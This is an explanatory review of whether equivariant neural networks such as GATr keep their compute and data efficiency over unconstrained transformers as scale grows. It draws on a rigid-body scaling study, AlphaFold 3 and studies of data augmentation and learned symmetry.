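# Do equivariant neural networks keep their efficiency advantage at scale?

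## What is an equivariant network, and why might scale make it unnecessary?

An equivariant neural network has an architecture that guarantees a symmetry, so that when the input is rotated or shifted, the output changes in exactly the matching way. Researchers mainly use these networks for problems in physical space, such as predicting how molecules behave or how objects collide, because the laws of physics do not depend on which way the coordinate axes point. An ordinary network has to learn the symmetry from data. With enough data and computing power it may be able to do so, and the special architecture may then be unnecessary. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2025), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this by training both kinds of network on simulations of colliding rigid objects. Other groups have run related tests on molecules.

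An interatomic potential is a model that predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' types and positions. Rotating the molecule by 90 degrees leaves its energy unchanged, so energy is *invariant* under rotation. The force vectors rotate with the atoms, so they are *equivariant*. More generally, a function f is equivariant to a group of transformations if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change, so f(g·x) = f(x). The relevant group here is E(3), which contains the translations, rotations and reflections of three-dimensional space.

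*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) defines the force on an atom as the negative slope of the energy with respect to that atom's position. So if the energy does not depend on the molecule's orientation, the forces must rotate with the molecule.

An ordinary network isn't automatically equivariant because it works on lists of coordinates, and a rotation changes the numbers in the list. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out that, to a computer, a protein turned even slightly is a different object. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives an example using ReLU, a standard network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating the arrow (1, 1) by 180 degrees gives (−1, −1), and applying ReLU then gives (0, 0). Applying ReLU first leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and rotating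 it then gives (−1, −1). ReLU is not equivariant because the result depends on the order of the two steps.

### Architecture or augmentation

One remedy is to allow only operations that respect the symmetry. In another toy example from Lippmann and Hamprecht, a single layer has to predict an object's acceleration from two forces and a mass. An ordinary layer with these seven input numbers and three output numbers has 21 weights and 3 offsets, all free to take any value. If the predicted acceleration must rotate whenever the forces do, the offsets must be zero, since a nonzero offset would be an arrow that doesn't rotate. The mass has no direction, so a linear layer cannot turn it into an arrow. Each force can only be multiplied by a single number, because any other linear treatment of its three components would single out an axis. This leaves two of the 24 numbers free, one for each force.

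An equivariant network can still represent Newton's second law. The law adds the forces with equal weight and divides by the mass, and dividing a vector by a scalar such as mass does not change its direction. Practical equivariant networks contain a step of this kind, which scales a whole vector by a function of a scalar.

The architecture restricts the functions that the network can represent. For example, no setting of the weights can make a force stronger just because it points north. If the problem has this symmetry, the excluded functions were all wrong anyway, but the restriction still has a drawback because it applies to every layer as well as to the final answer. Chaitanya Joshi, in *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, notes that one can see equivariance as a hard constraint that limits what a model can express. Many equivariant networks also need more computation because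 they carry features more complex than vectors, up to some maximum order L, and combine them at every layer. Done naively, the computation needed to combine them grows as L⁶. A later method cut this to L³, according to Lippmann and Hamprecht, but today's graphics processors are still more efficient at the large, plain matrix multiplications of an ordinary transformer. Joshi says equivariant networks are orders of magnitude slower to train.

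The other remedy, data augmentation, changes the training data instead of the architecture. Each time a molecule is used in training, the software rotates it at random and rotates the correct forces to match. After enough examples, the network should give consistent answers in every orientation. This works with any network and any symmetry, and it takes a few lines of code. However, Lippmann and Hamprecht note that the network learns the symmetry only approximately, with no guarantee that it will hold on inputs unlike those in training.

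### The bitter lesson and the reply to it

The best-known argument for leaving symmetry out of the architecture comes from an essay that doesn't discuss equivariant networks. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat all others, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Chess researchers built human understanding of the game into their programs, but a program that relied on massive search defeated Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

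Sutton writes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but "in the long run it plateaus and even inhibits further progress". This is partly because researchers' time is limited, and partly because human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it worse at using computation. The second reason is very close to the complaint about how equivariant networks run on graphics processors.

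Sutton's essay can be cited both for and against building rotational symmetry into a network. It lists symmetries, along with space and objects, among the things that researchers should stop building in. But Sutton's main target is "building in how we think we think", and the symmetry of space is not a theory about thinking. He also concedes that modern vision networks, one of his own success stories, keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is equivariant under translation because it applies the same filter at every position in an image, so shifting the image shifts the result.

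Brehmer and colleagues give a reason to expect that equivariance could still help at scale. They describe training as narrowing down a set of candidate functions as evidence comes in. An unconstrained model, whose architecture does not enforce the symmetry, starts from virtually all functions. An equivariant model starts from the much smaller set that obeys the symmetry, and can use all its training to narrow that set further. This argument applies even with an endless supply of fresh examples, because every training step takes computation and the equivariant model may need fewer steps.

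Brehmer and colleagues offer this only as a reason to expect an advantage, and there is some theory behind it. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) proves that a known invariance can reduce the number of examples needed in kernel regression, a simpler and better understood learning method. It can do so in two ways, one of which amounts to lowering the dimension of the problem. A lower dimension can change how fast the error falls with more data, as well as how large it is to begin with. For rotations, though, the reduction in dimension is modest. A rotation in space has three degrees of freedom, so a molecule of 20 atoms goes from 60 coordinates to 57. The result also may not hold for transformers, so settling the question takes an experiment.

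### What the experiment would have to show

The tool for such an experiment is the scaling law. In many areas of machine learning, a network's loss (its error on test examples) falls as a power of the computation C that goes into training it:

loss = F / C^γ

Taking logarithms gives log(loss) = log F − γ log C, which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. The prefactor F sets the height of the line and the exponent γ sets how steeply it falls. Exponents are usually small, so a modest gap in loss can correspond to a large gap in computation. With γ = 0.25, for example, halving the loss takes sixteen times the computation. If two models share this exponent and one has half the prefactor of the other, the one with the lower prefactor reaches any given loss with a sixteenth of the computation. The other model's compute multiplier, the ratio of the computation it needs to the computation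 the better model needs for the same loss, is 16.

A fair comparison also requires training each model as well as the compute budget allows. The same budget can train a large model briefly or a small model for longer, and some balance of model size and training length between these extremes gives the lowest loss. Training with that balance is called compute-optimal. The best balance may differ between architectures, so using the same one for both could put either at a disadvantage.

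If an equivariant model starts out with a lower compute-optimal loss than an unconstrained one, the dispute is over how quickly each model's loss falls as compute increases.

If the lines converge, scale is erasing the advantage and Sutton is right. Two straight lines that converge must eventually cross, and past that point the built-in symmetry would hurt performance, but the crossing may be far away. Suppose the equivariant model starts with half the loss of a non-equivariant model, but has a scaling exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.30. The non-equivariant model catches up only after the budget has grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. An experiment that covers a factor of a thousand would not reach the crossing, so researchers would have to infer it from a small difference between two fitted exponents.

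If the lines run parallel, the exponents are equal and the compute multiplier is the same at every budget. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe this as the common view of architectures in general, that a better one lowers the loss by a constant factor without changing the slope. They cite the bitter lesson as part of the support for that view, but Sutton predicts a plateau, which would be much worse for equivariance than parallel lines. A constant sixteenfold saving would still be worth having, and it would save more total compute on a large training run than on a small one.

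If the lines diverge, the equivariant model has the steeper slope, and the non-equivariant model needs a growing multiple of the data or compute to match it. Building in this kind of knowledge would then help more as scale increases, the opposite of what the bitter lesson predicts. *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (2021) gave an early hint of this, reporting the surprising result that equivariance changed the slope of the error against the amount of training data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh later reported diverging lines for compute as well, again on interatomic potentials, whereas Brehmer and colleagues found roughly parallel lines on rigid bodies.

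### Why the question was pressing in 2024

By 2024 two prominent models had dropped equivariance, and both did well. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure predictor from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had used an equivariant module to place atoms in space. Its successor, introduced in May 2024 in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), works on raw atom coordinates "without rotational frames or any equivariant processing". Its final stage is a diffusion model, trained to recover the true atom positions from ones with random noise added. The team had noticed that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only slightly. The old representation was also awkward for the DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules that the new system had to handle. They found that the architecture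 needed no built-in invariance or equivariance, and left both out for simplicity.

The problem is still symmetric, and AlphaFold 3 handles this through data augmentation. According to the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *Architectural highlights of AlphaFold3*, the software recentres each structure, then randomly rotates and shifts it at every diffusion step. Training also aligns the prediction with the true structure before measuring the error, so a wrong overall orientation is not penalised. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* argues that this approach is theoretically weak on its own, because a function could score almost perfectly in training and still fail to generate realistic structures.

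Abramson and colleagues support their choice by citing an earlier model from Apple, described in *Swallowing the Bitter Pill* (Wang, Elhag and colleagues, 2023). The model generates conformers, the low-energy shapes that a molecule can take. Competing systems used equivariant networks or represented a molecule by the twist angles of its bonds, while Apple's used a general-purpose transformer to predict atom positions directly. On a collection of drug-like molecules, the strongest competitor, Torsional Diffusion, reproduced 72.7% of the reference shapes to within 0.75 ångström. Apple's smallest model, with 13 million parameters, reproduced 79.4%, and its largest, with 242 million, reproduced 84.7%. Wang and colleagues suggested that this might be a "bitter lesson" moment for their field.

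Scale may make equivariance unnecessary, but neither AlphaFold 3 nor Apple's model isolates its effect. AlphaFold 3 differs from its predecessor in its training data, main network and output stage, so we can't attribute its accuracy to the lack of equivariance. Torsional Diffusion has other components besides built-in symmetry, including a rule-based chemistry program that sometimes fails on large molecules. Apple's headline models were also trained without random rotations. When Wang and colleagues gave each molecule in a set of smaller molecules its own rotation, performance dropped, and they suspected that the original data had a preferred orientation. With fresh random rotations throughout training, the model reproduced somewhat fewer of the reference shapes, and a larger model recovered most of the loss. They took this as proof that scale can replace built-in symmetry. But the larger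 model needs more compute, and a compute multiplier measures how much more.

Both systems also generate structures, and Joshi argues that this is the task where a model needs equivariance least. If a diffusion model receives the same noisy molecule in two orientations, it can return two different shapes without harm, as long as both are plausible. But an interatomic potential is wrong if the energy it gives a molecule changes when the molecule is rotated.

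This debate concerns problems with a symmetry that is exact and known in advance, which is partly why Brehmer and colleagues chose rigid-body physics. Much of the confidence in scale comes from language models, but sentences can't be rotated, so the success of scaling there doesn't show whether building in a rotational symmetry is worthwhile. Both networks in the rigid-body study have some symmetry built in. Even in the ordinary transformer, reordering the pieces of the scene only reorders the outputs. The equivariant network shares that property and adds E(3), and the experiment measures how much this addition helps.

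## Does an equivariant transformer make better use of compute?

Brehmer and colleagues tested networks on simulated collisions. Each scene lasts 96 frames, or two seconds, and contains 3 to 10 rigid objects that move under gravity and hit a flat floor and each other. The training set has 400,000 scenes, and the validation and test sets have 1,000 each. The surface of each object is a mesh of 98 to 2,160 flat faces. A network receives the positions of all the mesh vertices at two successive time steps and must predict their positions at the next one.

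Both networks treat each mesh face as a token, the unit that a transformer processes. An average scene has about 5,500 tokens, and each carries the face's position, orientation and current velocity.

The baseline transformer, which is the unconstrained network, shares several features with the equivariant one besides ignoring the order of the faces. In both networks, half of the attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens, are restricted to faces of the same object, which encodes which faces belong together. Both networks also keep objects rigid. They predict a shift and a rotation for each face, and the software averages these predictions over the object and moves it as a whole. Enforcing rigidity this way improved performance substantially in early tests. The baseline is therefore a strong one that lacks only the constraint that makes the other network equivariant.

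Gravity always points down the z axis in these simulations, so tilting the objects alone would change the physics. Tilting the entire scene, including the floor and gravity, gives another valid scene, and a network can in principle infer the direction of gravity from the floor, which is one of the input objects. But every training and test scene is upright, so the baseline never has to handle a tilted floor, and failing on one would not lower its measured performance. The comparison can therefore only show an advantage for the equivariant model on upright scenes.

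### How GATr keeps the symmetry

*Geometric Algebra Transformer* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the equivariant network, GATr, the year before the rigid-body study first appeared. GATr suits a controlled comparison because it closely follows the standard transformer design.

An ordinary transformer describes each token by a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. GATr keeps a few of these numbers, called scalar channels, and adds multivectors, which are blocks of 16 numbers with a fixed geometric meaning. Multivectors come from geometric algebra, where vectors can be multiplied as well as added. The algebra has a basis vector for each axis of space, e₁, e₂ and e₃, and a fourth, e₀, which makes it possible to write a shift as a multiplication. The vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃ each square to 1, e₀ squares to 0, and swapping two different basis vectors flips the sign of their product.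 Under these rules, any longer product reduces to one in which each basis vector appears at most once. There are 2⁴ = 16 such products, which *LaB-GATr* (2024) lists as one scalar, four vectors, six bivectors (products of two basis vectors), four trivectors and one pseudoscalar.

In this scheme a vector represents a plane, a bivector represents the line where two planes meet, and a trivector represents the point where three planes meet. Rotations, shifts and reflections are also multivectors. Applying a transformation u to an object x gives u x u⁻¹, with an extra sign change for some objects if u is a reflection. The same formula moves points, lines and planes, so GATr can store absolute positions and still respect the symmetry. Most equivariant networks can't do this and instead use positions relative to some centre.

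An unrestricted linear map from one multivector to another has 16 × 16 = 256 free weights. Requiring E(3) equivariance leaves nine. Five rescale the scalar, vector, bivector, trivector and pseudoscalar parts, and the other four multiply a part by e₀. These maps hardly mix the parts, so GATr also multiplies pairs of multivectors, which lets it construct new quantities such as the shift from one point to another. To preserve equivariance, it scales a whole multivector by a function of its scalar part instead of using an operation like ReLU.

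In a standard transformer, attention scores each pair of tokens with a dot product, turns the scores into weights, and gives each token a weighted average of information from the others. GATr does the same but uses the algebra's inner product, which involves only the eight components without e₀. This inner product doesn't change when the scene moves or turns, so the weights don't change either, and the weighted average of multivectors turns with the scene. Another term makes the score depend on the distance between two points. All this is still dot-product attention, so GATr can run on software already optimised for ordinary transformers. In tests in *Geometric Algebra Transformer*, it scaled to tens of thousands of tokens, while two older equivariant networks ran out of memory at about a hundredth of that size.

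### Counting the compute

To compare the two models at equal cost, Brehmer and colleagues estimated the arithmetic in a training run with a simple formula:

C ≈ ξND

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens processed in training, and ξ is the number of operations per parameter per token. For an ordinary transformer, ξ is 6. The forward pass takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, takes about four.

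GATr's ξ is higher because it reuses its parameters. A map between two multivectors takes 256 multiplications but has only nine parameters, so a network with only multivector channels would have ξ = 6 × 256/9, or about 171. The study's mix of multivector and scalar channels gives a ξ of about 61. With the same number of parameters and tokens, GATr therefore does about ten times as much arithmetic as the baseline, a difference that a comparison at equal model size would ignore.

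Brehmer and colleagues trained models with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ of these nominal FLOPs. At each budget they tried several splits between model size and training length, and they then fitted the following law to each architecture separately:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term is the loss from the model being too small, and the second is the loss from training being too short. Scaling laws for language models usually also include a constant for the error that no model can remove. The physics here is deterministic, so there is no obvious reason to expect a large constant, and cross-validation favoured setting it to zero.

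For the baseline the fit gave L = 1.27/N^0.909 + 0.202/D^0.379. For GATr it gave L = 0.000282/N^0.348 + 469/D^0.734. Choosing the best N and D for each budget turns these into the compute-optimal laws:

- baseline transformer: L = 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

### How much compute does equivariance save?

GATr's loss was lower by a factor of about two at every budget, which corresponds to a much larger factor in compute. Brehmer and colleagues don't report a compute multiplier, so we calculated the figures in this table from their published fits.

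| Budget for GATr (nominal FLOPs) | Baseline loss ÷ GATr loss | Compute multiplier | Best baseline size (parameters) | Best GATr size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.3 | 21 | 250,000 | 4,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.1 | 16 | 490,000 | 19,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.0 | 12 | 960,000 | 89,000 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.8 | 9 | 1,900,000 | 420,000 |

The multiplier is the ratio of the two laws' losses raised to the power 1/0.268, where 0.268 is the exponent in the baseline's scaling law. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs the loss ratio is about 2.3, and the unrounded ratio gives a multiplier of about 21. The baseline would therefore need 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to match GATr's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

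The multiplier falls by more than half over the tested range, which seems to support Sutton's argument. If both central fits held indefinitely, the lines would cross near 10²⁷ FLOPs.

That crossing shouldn't be read as a forecast, because it depends on a difference of 0.032 between two exponents, and the data don't establish that they differ at all. The 95% confidence interval is 0.213 to 0.284 for the baseline's exponent and 0.212 to 0.267 for GATr's. The results are compatible with equal exponents, and also with a slightly steeper line for GATr. If the twofold gap in the middle of the tested range is right and only the slopes are in doubt, halving the difference to 0.016 moves the crossing to about 10³⁷ FLOPs, and increasing it to 0.05 moves it to around 10²⁴. With no difference, the lines never cross. The experiment covers a thousandfold range of compute, and the central estimate of the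 crossing is at a hundred million times the top of that range.

The intervals for the prefactors also overlap (0.124 to 1.89 for the baseline, 0.052 to 0.517 for GATr), but this doesn't cast doubt on GATr's advantage within the tested range, which was measured directly. The prefactor is the loss that the law would give at a budget of one FLOP, sixteen orders of magnitude below the smallest experiment, so a tiny change in slope changes it a great deal.

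The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. Brehmer and colleagues got them by refitting the laws to 10,000 random resamples of their experiments, which accounts for the limited number of training runs but not for poorly chosen settings or a law of the wrong form. Fewer than 95% of the measurements fell inside the bands, and the largest GATr models did worse than the law predicted. GATr's advantage may fade faster than the fit implies, or the team's hand-tuned settings may simply have suited large GATr models less well.

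The experiment gives good evidence of a large saving in nominal compute between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, but very little evidence about whether that saving shrinks as compute grows. Brehmer and colleagues describe the saving as approximately constant.

### Larger models or longer training?

The two models differ more clearly in how best to divide additional compute between model size and training tokens. The best model size grows with compute C as C^a, where a is 0.294 for the baseline and 0.678 for GATr, and the confidence intervals are far apart (0.215 to 0.307 against 0.619 to 0.711). With ten times the compute, the best baseline is about twice as large and trains on five times as many tokens, while the best GATr is nearly five times as large and trains on about twice as many.

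This follows from the fitted laws. Doubling the baseline's size nearly halves the part of its loss that comes from being too small, so it needs only a modest increase in size, and the rest of the budget should go into training. In GATr, the loss from too little training falls quickly with more training, while doubling the model's size removes only about a fifth of the loss from being too small.

The best GATr is smaller than the best baseline at every compute budget, as expected of a model that does more computation per parameter, but the relative difference shrinks as the budget grows. In the table, GATr has about a sixtieth of the baseline's parameters at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and between a fifth and a quarter at 10¹⁹.

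Choosing the wrong model size could reverse the result. Suppose someone with 10¹⁶ FLOPs trained a GATr with 250,000 parameters, the best size for the baseline. The budget would run out before the model had trained for long enough, and by the fitted law its loss would be about seven times the lowest loss GATr could reach with that budget and three times the lowest the baseline could reach. A researcher who swapped equivariant layers into an existing transformer and kept its size could easily conclude that equivariance wastes compute.

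Brehmer and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the difference in allocation. First, ordinary transformers are a more mature design, and may start training from better initial weights and so need fewer steps to reach a good result. Second, a GATr is much narrower than an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers. Third, an object in free flight follows a simple path, which GATr can represent with a few multivector channels because the necessary multiplication is built into the network, so even a tiny GATr does well. To reduce the loss further, it has to predict exactly when and how objects collide, and for this it may need many scalar channels, much as the baseline does.

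None of these has been tested. If the one about physics is right, and GATr's head start comes mostly from free flight, its advantage should shrink as collisions come to account for most of the remaining error. One could check this by measuring the loss separately for objects in flight and objects in contact.

### Does the saving survive on real hardware?

In the study, training times for two models with the same nominal FLOPs could differ by as much as a factor of ten. Small models and GATr both used the graphics processors inefficiently. GATr's implementation splits the work into many small operations and is often held up by the computer's main processor. If GATr took ten times as long at every budget, the multiplier of 21 at the bottom of the range would shrink to about 2 in training time, and the multiplier of 9 at the top would become a slight disadvantage.

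It is unclear how much of this slowness is permanent. Larger models used the hardware better, and the team knowingly left some capacity idle by fixing the batch size (the number of examples processed at once) at 64 for simplicity. *Geometric Algebra Transformer* had earlier reported that GATr was slower than an ordinary transformer on small inputs but about as fast on large ones, where attention takes up most of the time and both networks use the same code for it. Brehmer and colleagues defend nominal FLOPs as the best available predictor of how long each model would take to run after enough engineering. That is reasonable if somebody does the engineering for equivariant transformers that ordinary transformers have already had.

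The nominal count is also inaccurate. It covers only the linear layers and omits the work of comparing tokens in attention. This is a fair approximation when the model is very large compared with the length of its input, but here the best GATr at the lowest budget has about 4,000 parameters and an average scene has 5,500 tokens, so the approximation fails. Both models do this uncounted work, and it isn't obvious which of them the omission favours. The formula also overcounts the work in GATr's linear layers. Only 24 of the 256 entries in GATr's map between two multivectors can be nonzero, yet the formula counts all 256. Software that skipped the zeros would do much less arithmetic, but it might not run any faster because graphics processors are built for full matrices.

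### Is it the symmetry or the geometry?

GATr differs from the baseline in more than its symmetry. It represents points, planes and velocities in a form suited to them, and it can multiply these quantities together in one step, whereas the baseline has to build such products out of general-purpose layers. GATr is also not just the baseline with some of its weights fixed, so the comparison only loosely fits the picture of an equivariant model as one that searches a smaller part of the same space of functions. Some of the saving may come from GATr's representations and built-in products rather than from its symmetry.

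An experiment in *Geometric Algebra Transformer* helps separate the effects of equivariance and geometric algebra. The task was to predict where a star and several planets would end up under gravity. GATr, which has both features, clearly outperformed the non-equivariant networks, including GCA-GNN, which uses geometric algebra. SEGNN and the SE(3)-Transformer, which are equivariant but don't use geometric algebra, needed more training examples than GATr but reached the same error once they had enough. On this task, equivariance appears to account for most of the final accuracy, and geometric algebra for some of the data efficiency. The evidence is only suggestive, because GCA-GNN is also a graph network rather than a transformer.

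The choice of algebra matters, though. *Euclidean, Projective, Conformal* (2023) compares versions of GATr built on different geometric algebras, all with the same symmetry. The simplest version based on the 16-component algebra performed poorly because, without an additional operation called the join, it can't express some basic functions, such as the distance between two points. The original GATr, which includes the join, was among the two best. A version based on a smaller algebra took the least compute to run but tended to overfit sooner. If networks with the same symmetry can differ this much, the multiplier of 9 to 21 describes GATr as a whole, and another equivariant design could have a very different one.

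The rigid-body study doesn't include the control that would settle the matter, which is a transformer with GATr's multivectors and multiplications but unrestricted weights, trained at the same budgets. The study covers one task and two families of models. Neither family is as accurate as specialised collision simulators, which the team left out to focus on general-purpose designs.

The study's compute budgets are also tiny by current standards. Its maximum was 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a millionth of the roughly 10²⁵ FLOPs it cites for training language models. That comparison is now out of date. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, almost a hundred million times the study's maximum. Brehmer and colleagues saw no sign of the power laws breaking down by 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and they make no claim about larger budgets.

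## Does equivariance save data, or can a model learn the symmetry from examples?

Both networks had practically unlimited fresh scenes in the compute experiment, but Brehmer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which data were scarce. They fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ nominal FLOPs, gave each architecture its best model size and training length for that budget, and varied the number of unique training tokens from 2 × 10⁶ to 2 × 10¹¹. At about 5,500 tokens per scene, that is from roughly 370 scenes to 37 million. Because the total amount of training stayed the same, a network with the smallest training set saw the same few hundred scenes over many epochs (passes through the training set), while one with the largest set saw each scene once.

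The experiment compared the baseline transformer, GATr, and the baseline with data augmentation. The augmentation used only horizontal shifts and rotations about the direction of gravity, chosen anew each epoch. These keep every scene upright, as in the test set. With tilted copies, the baseline would have spent part of its training learning to handle scenes that the test doesn't include.

GATr's lead over the plain baseline was much larger on small training sets than on big ones, but with augmentation the baseline did as well as GATr after thousands of epochs. When there was enough data to train on each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and GATr kept its roughly twofold lead in loss.

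This pattern makes sense if augmentation works by adding variety. A network that trains on the same scene thousands of times can fit its exact coordinates, and rotating the scene each time makes that harder. Rotating a scene the network has not trained on just replaces one new scene with another. Augmentation can therefore make up for a shortage of data, but it did not narrow the compute gap.

Brehmer and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2024 workshop version that augmentation "closes this gap", and in the 2025 version they added "given sufficient epochs". They have no formula for how many epochs are sufficient. They tried an existing scaling law for repeated data, but it fitted poorly, so the experiment gives no data exponents to compare.

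### Does the saving come from the symmetry?

Lilja and Tassin (2026), in *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering*, found a similar result when they trained small networks to predict how a slab with a hexagonal pattern of holes transmits light. The problem has 12 rotation and reflection symmetries. A plain network needed about ten times as much data as an augmented or equivariant one. The augmented and equivariant networks performed almost equally well, though the equivariant one was slightly better on large training sets. Only the equivariant network was exact where symmetry determines the answer. For example, if a hole is its own mirror image, light polarised in one direction can't come out polarised in the other, and the equivariant network always predicted zero for that transmission.

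A tenfold saving from 12 symmetries is close to what theory suggests. If a task has n symmetries, each example stands in for n examples, so an equivariant network should need about 1/n as much data. Adly (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, using a toy problem where n can be set freely. The network classifies points in a ring according to a petal pattern that repeats n times around the circle. The equivariant network averages its output over n rotated copies of the input. With n = 12, it needed 400 examples to reach 80% accuracy, while an unconstrained network needed 6,400.

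For n from 1 to 12, the saving grew roughly as n^1.28, where theory predicts an exponent of 1. The measured exponent is very uncertain. Adly's more cautious 95% interval runs from −0.63 to 1.72, and a rerun with more closely spaced training-set sizes gave −0.82 with an even wider interval.

Adly's control with a wrong symmetry is more informative. This network averages over the same number of rotated copies, but at angles that don't match the petals. It takes the same compute to run, yet it did worse than the network with the correct symmetry (a difference of 1.97 in the exponent, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 3.26). So the benefit depends on having the right constraint, not just one of the same size. Adly also concludes that a wrong symmetry is worse than none, but the estimated difference is −0.77, with an interval of −1.93 to 1.48, which includes zero. The study, which Adly calls exploratory,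 covers one synthetic task in two dimensions, with networks of 1,185 parameters.

### How much of the loss comes from imperfect symmetry?

An augmented network learns the symmetry only approximately. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, worked out how much of a network's loss comes from this. They rotate a molecule, run the network on it, and rotate the output back. An equivariant network gives the same answer whichever rotation they use, while an unconstrained one gives slightly different answers. The average of these answers over all rotations is a perfectly equivariant prediction. When the loss is the mean squared error, it splits exactly into two parts:

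loss = error of the rotation-averaged prediction + equivariance error

The equivariance error is the variance of the individual answers around their average.

Suppose the true value of one force component is 10, and a network tested in two orientations predicts 16 and 18 once its outputs are rotated back. The squared errors are 36 and 64, so the loss is their mean, 50. The average prediction is 17, which has a squared error of 49. Each prediction is 1 away from the average, so the equivariance error is 1. That is 2% of the loss, and the other 98% would remain even if the network predicted 17 in every orientation.

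Shen and colleagues tracked this share during the training of three molecular models. EScAIP predicts the forces on atoms. Proteína generates protein backbones by moving atoms step by step from random noise to a plausible structure. VoxMol removes noise from molecules represented as three-dimensional grids of densities.

| Model | Equivariance error after 1,000 to 10,000 steps (share of loss) | Later in training |
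|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | about 0.1% | rises to 0.3% in the standard run, but typically ends below 0.1% |
| Proteína | 2% or less | up to about 6%, depending on how much noise remains |
| VoxMol | about 2%, from 80% at the start | 5–10% after 50,000 steps |

The equivariance error's share of the total error fell early in training, and the fall took about the same number of steps whatever the size of the model or training set. Proteína reached its lowest share 4% of the way through the first epoch when trained on all 225,000 proteins. With a thousandth of the data, it took about as many steps, or around 53 epochs. The share later rose, mostly because the rotation-averaged error kept falling while the equivariance error leveled off. EScAIP trained on 5,000 examples or fewer was an exception, as its equivariance error itself increased, which looks like overfitting.

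EScAIP is a weak test of whether a network can learn symmetry, because most of the symmetry is built in. Its internal features don't change under rotation. Only the last layer can break the symmetry, since it has separate weights for the x, y and z components of the force. If these three sets of weights are equal, the network is exactly equivariant. Proteína and VoxMol started much further from equivariance and ended with larger errors.

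Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to the shape of the loss. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves steeply in some directions and barely in others. The condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, measures this difference. After 500 steps, it was about 1,000 times lower for the equivariance error than for the rotation-averaged error in EScAIP, 100 times lower in Proteína and 10 times lower in VoxMol. The symmetry is therefore easier to learn than the chemistry. Shen and colleagues computed these figures for only a small part of each network, such as 1,500 parameters in Proteína's last layer.

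Networks can learn a symmetry from some data without deliberate augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on turbulent flow came closer to equivariance as the training set grew, even without rotated copies of the examples. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near the walls, probably because a wall gives the flow preferred directions.

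### Does fast learning make the architecture unnecessary?

According to Shen and colleagues, an unconstrained network has a slightly higher loss because its symmetry is imperfect. An equivariant network avoids this extra loss, but they cite slowdowns of 10 to 100 times, partly because the code is less optimised, and evidence that equivariant networks can be harder to train. The unconstrained network may therefore reach a lower loss in the same number of GPU-hours.

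If imperfect symmetry were the only disadvantage of an unconstrained network, a modest amount of extra compute would make up for it. Using the exponent of 0.268 that Brehmer and colleagues fitted to their baseline, cutting loss by 2% takes about 8% more compute, and cutting it by 10% takes about 50% more. If so little compute could close the gap, an equivariant network that ran ten times slower would never be worthwhile.

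But an equivariant network might also have a lower rotation-averaged error. The equivariance error directly measures the improvement from averaging an existing network's predictions over all rotations. Shen and colleagues treat it as the improvement from training a symmetric model instead, leaving efficiency aside. In the example above, averaging lowers the loss from 50 to 49, but a network trained with the symmetry built in would have different weights, and its loss could be 25 or 60. Shen and colleagues studied only non-equivariant models, so their results don't show which is more likely.

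Their finding is therefore compatible with GATr's twofold lead on rigid bodies. Brehmer and colleagues didn't measure equivariance error, but if it made up 2% of their baseline's loss, removing it would leave 98% of that loss, while GATr's loss is about 50% of the baseline's. Almost all of GATr's advantage would then come from a better rotation-averaged prediction. Equivariance error would have to make up half of the baseline's loss to explain the whole gap. That seems unlikely, since the best baseline at 10¹⁸ FLOPs trains for about half a million steps, but someone would have to measure the error to be sure.

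An equivariant network could predict better overall because it applies the symmetry in every layer, so what it learns from a collision in one direction carries over to all others. An unconstrained network can give nearly symmetric outputs even if its inner layers don't follow the symmetry. When Shen and colleagues rotated a molecule, VoxMol's internal features did not rotate with it. They differed from the correctly rotated features about as much as the features of two different molecules differ from each other. The network may be learning the same chemistry separately for different orientations, which would waste data and capacity, but this is speculative.

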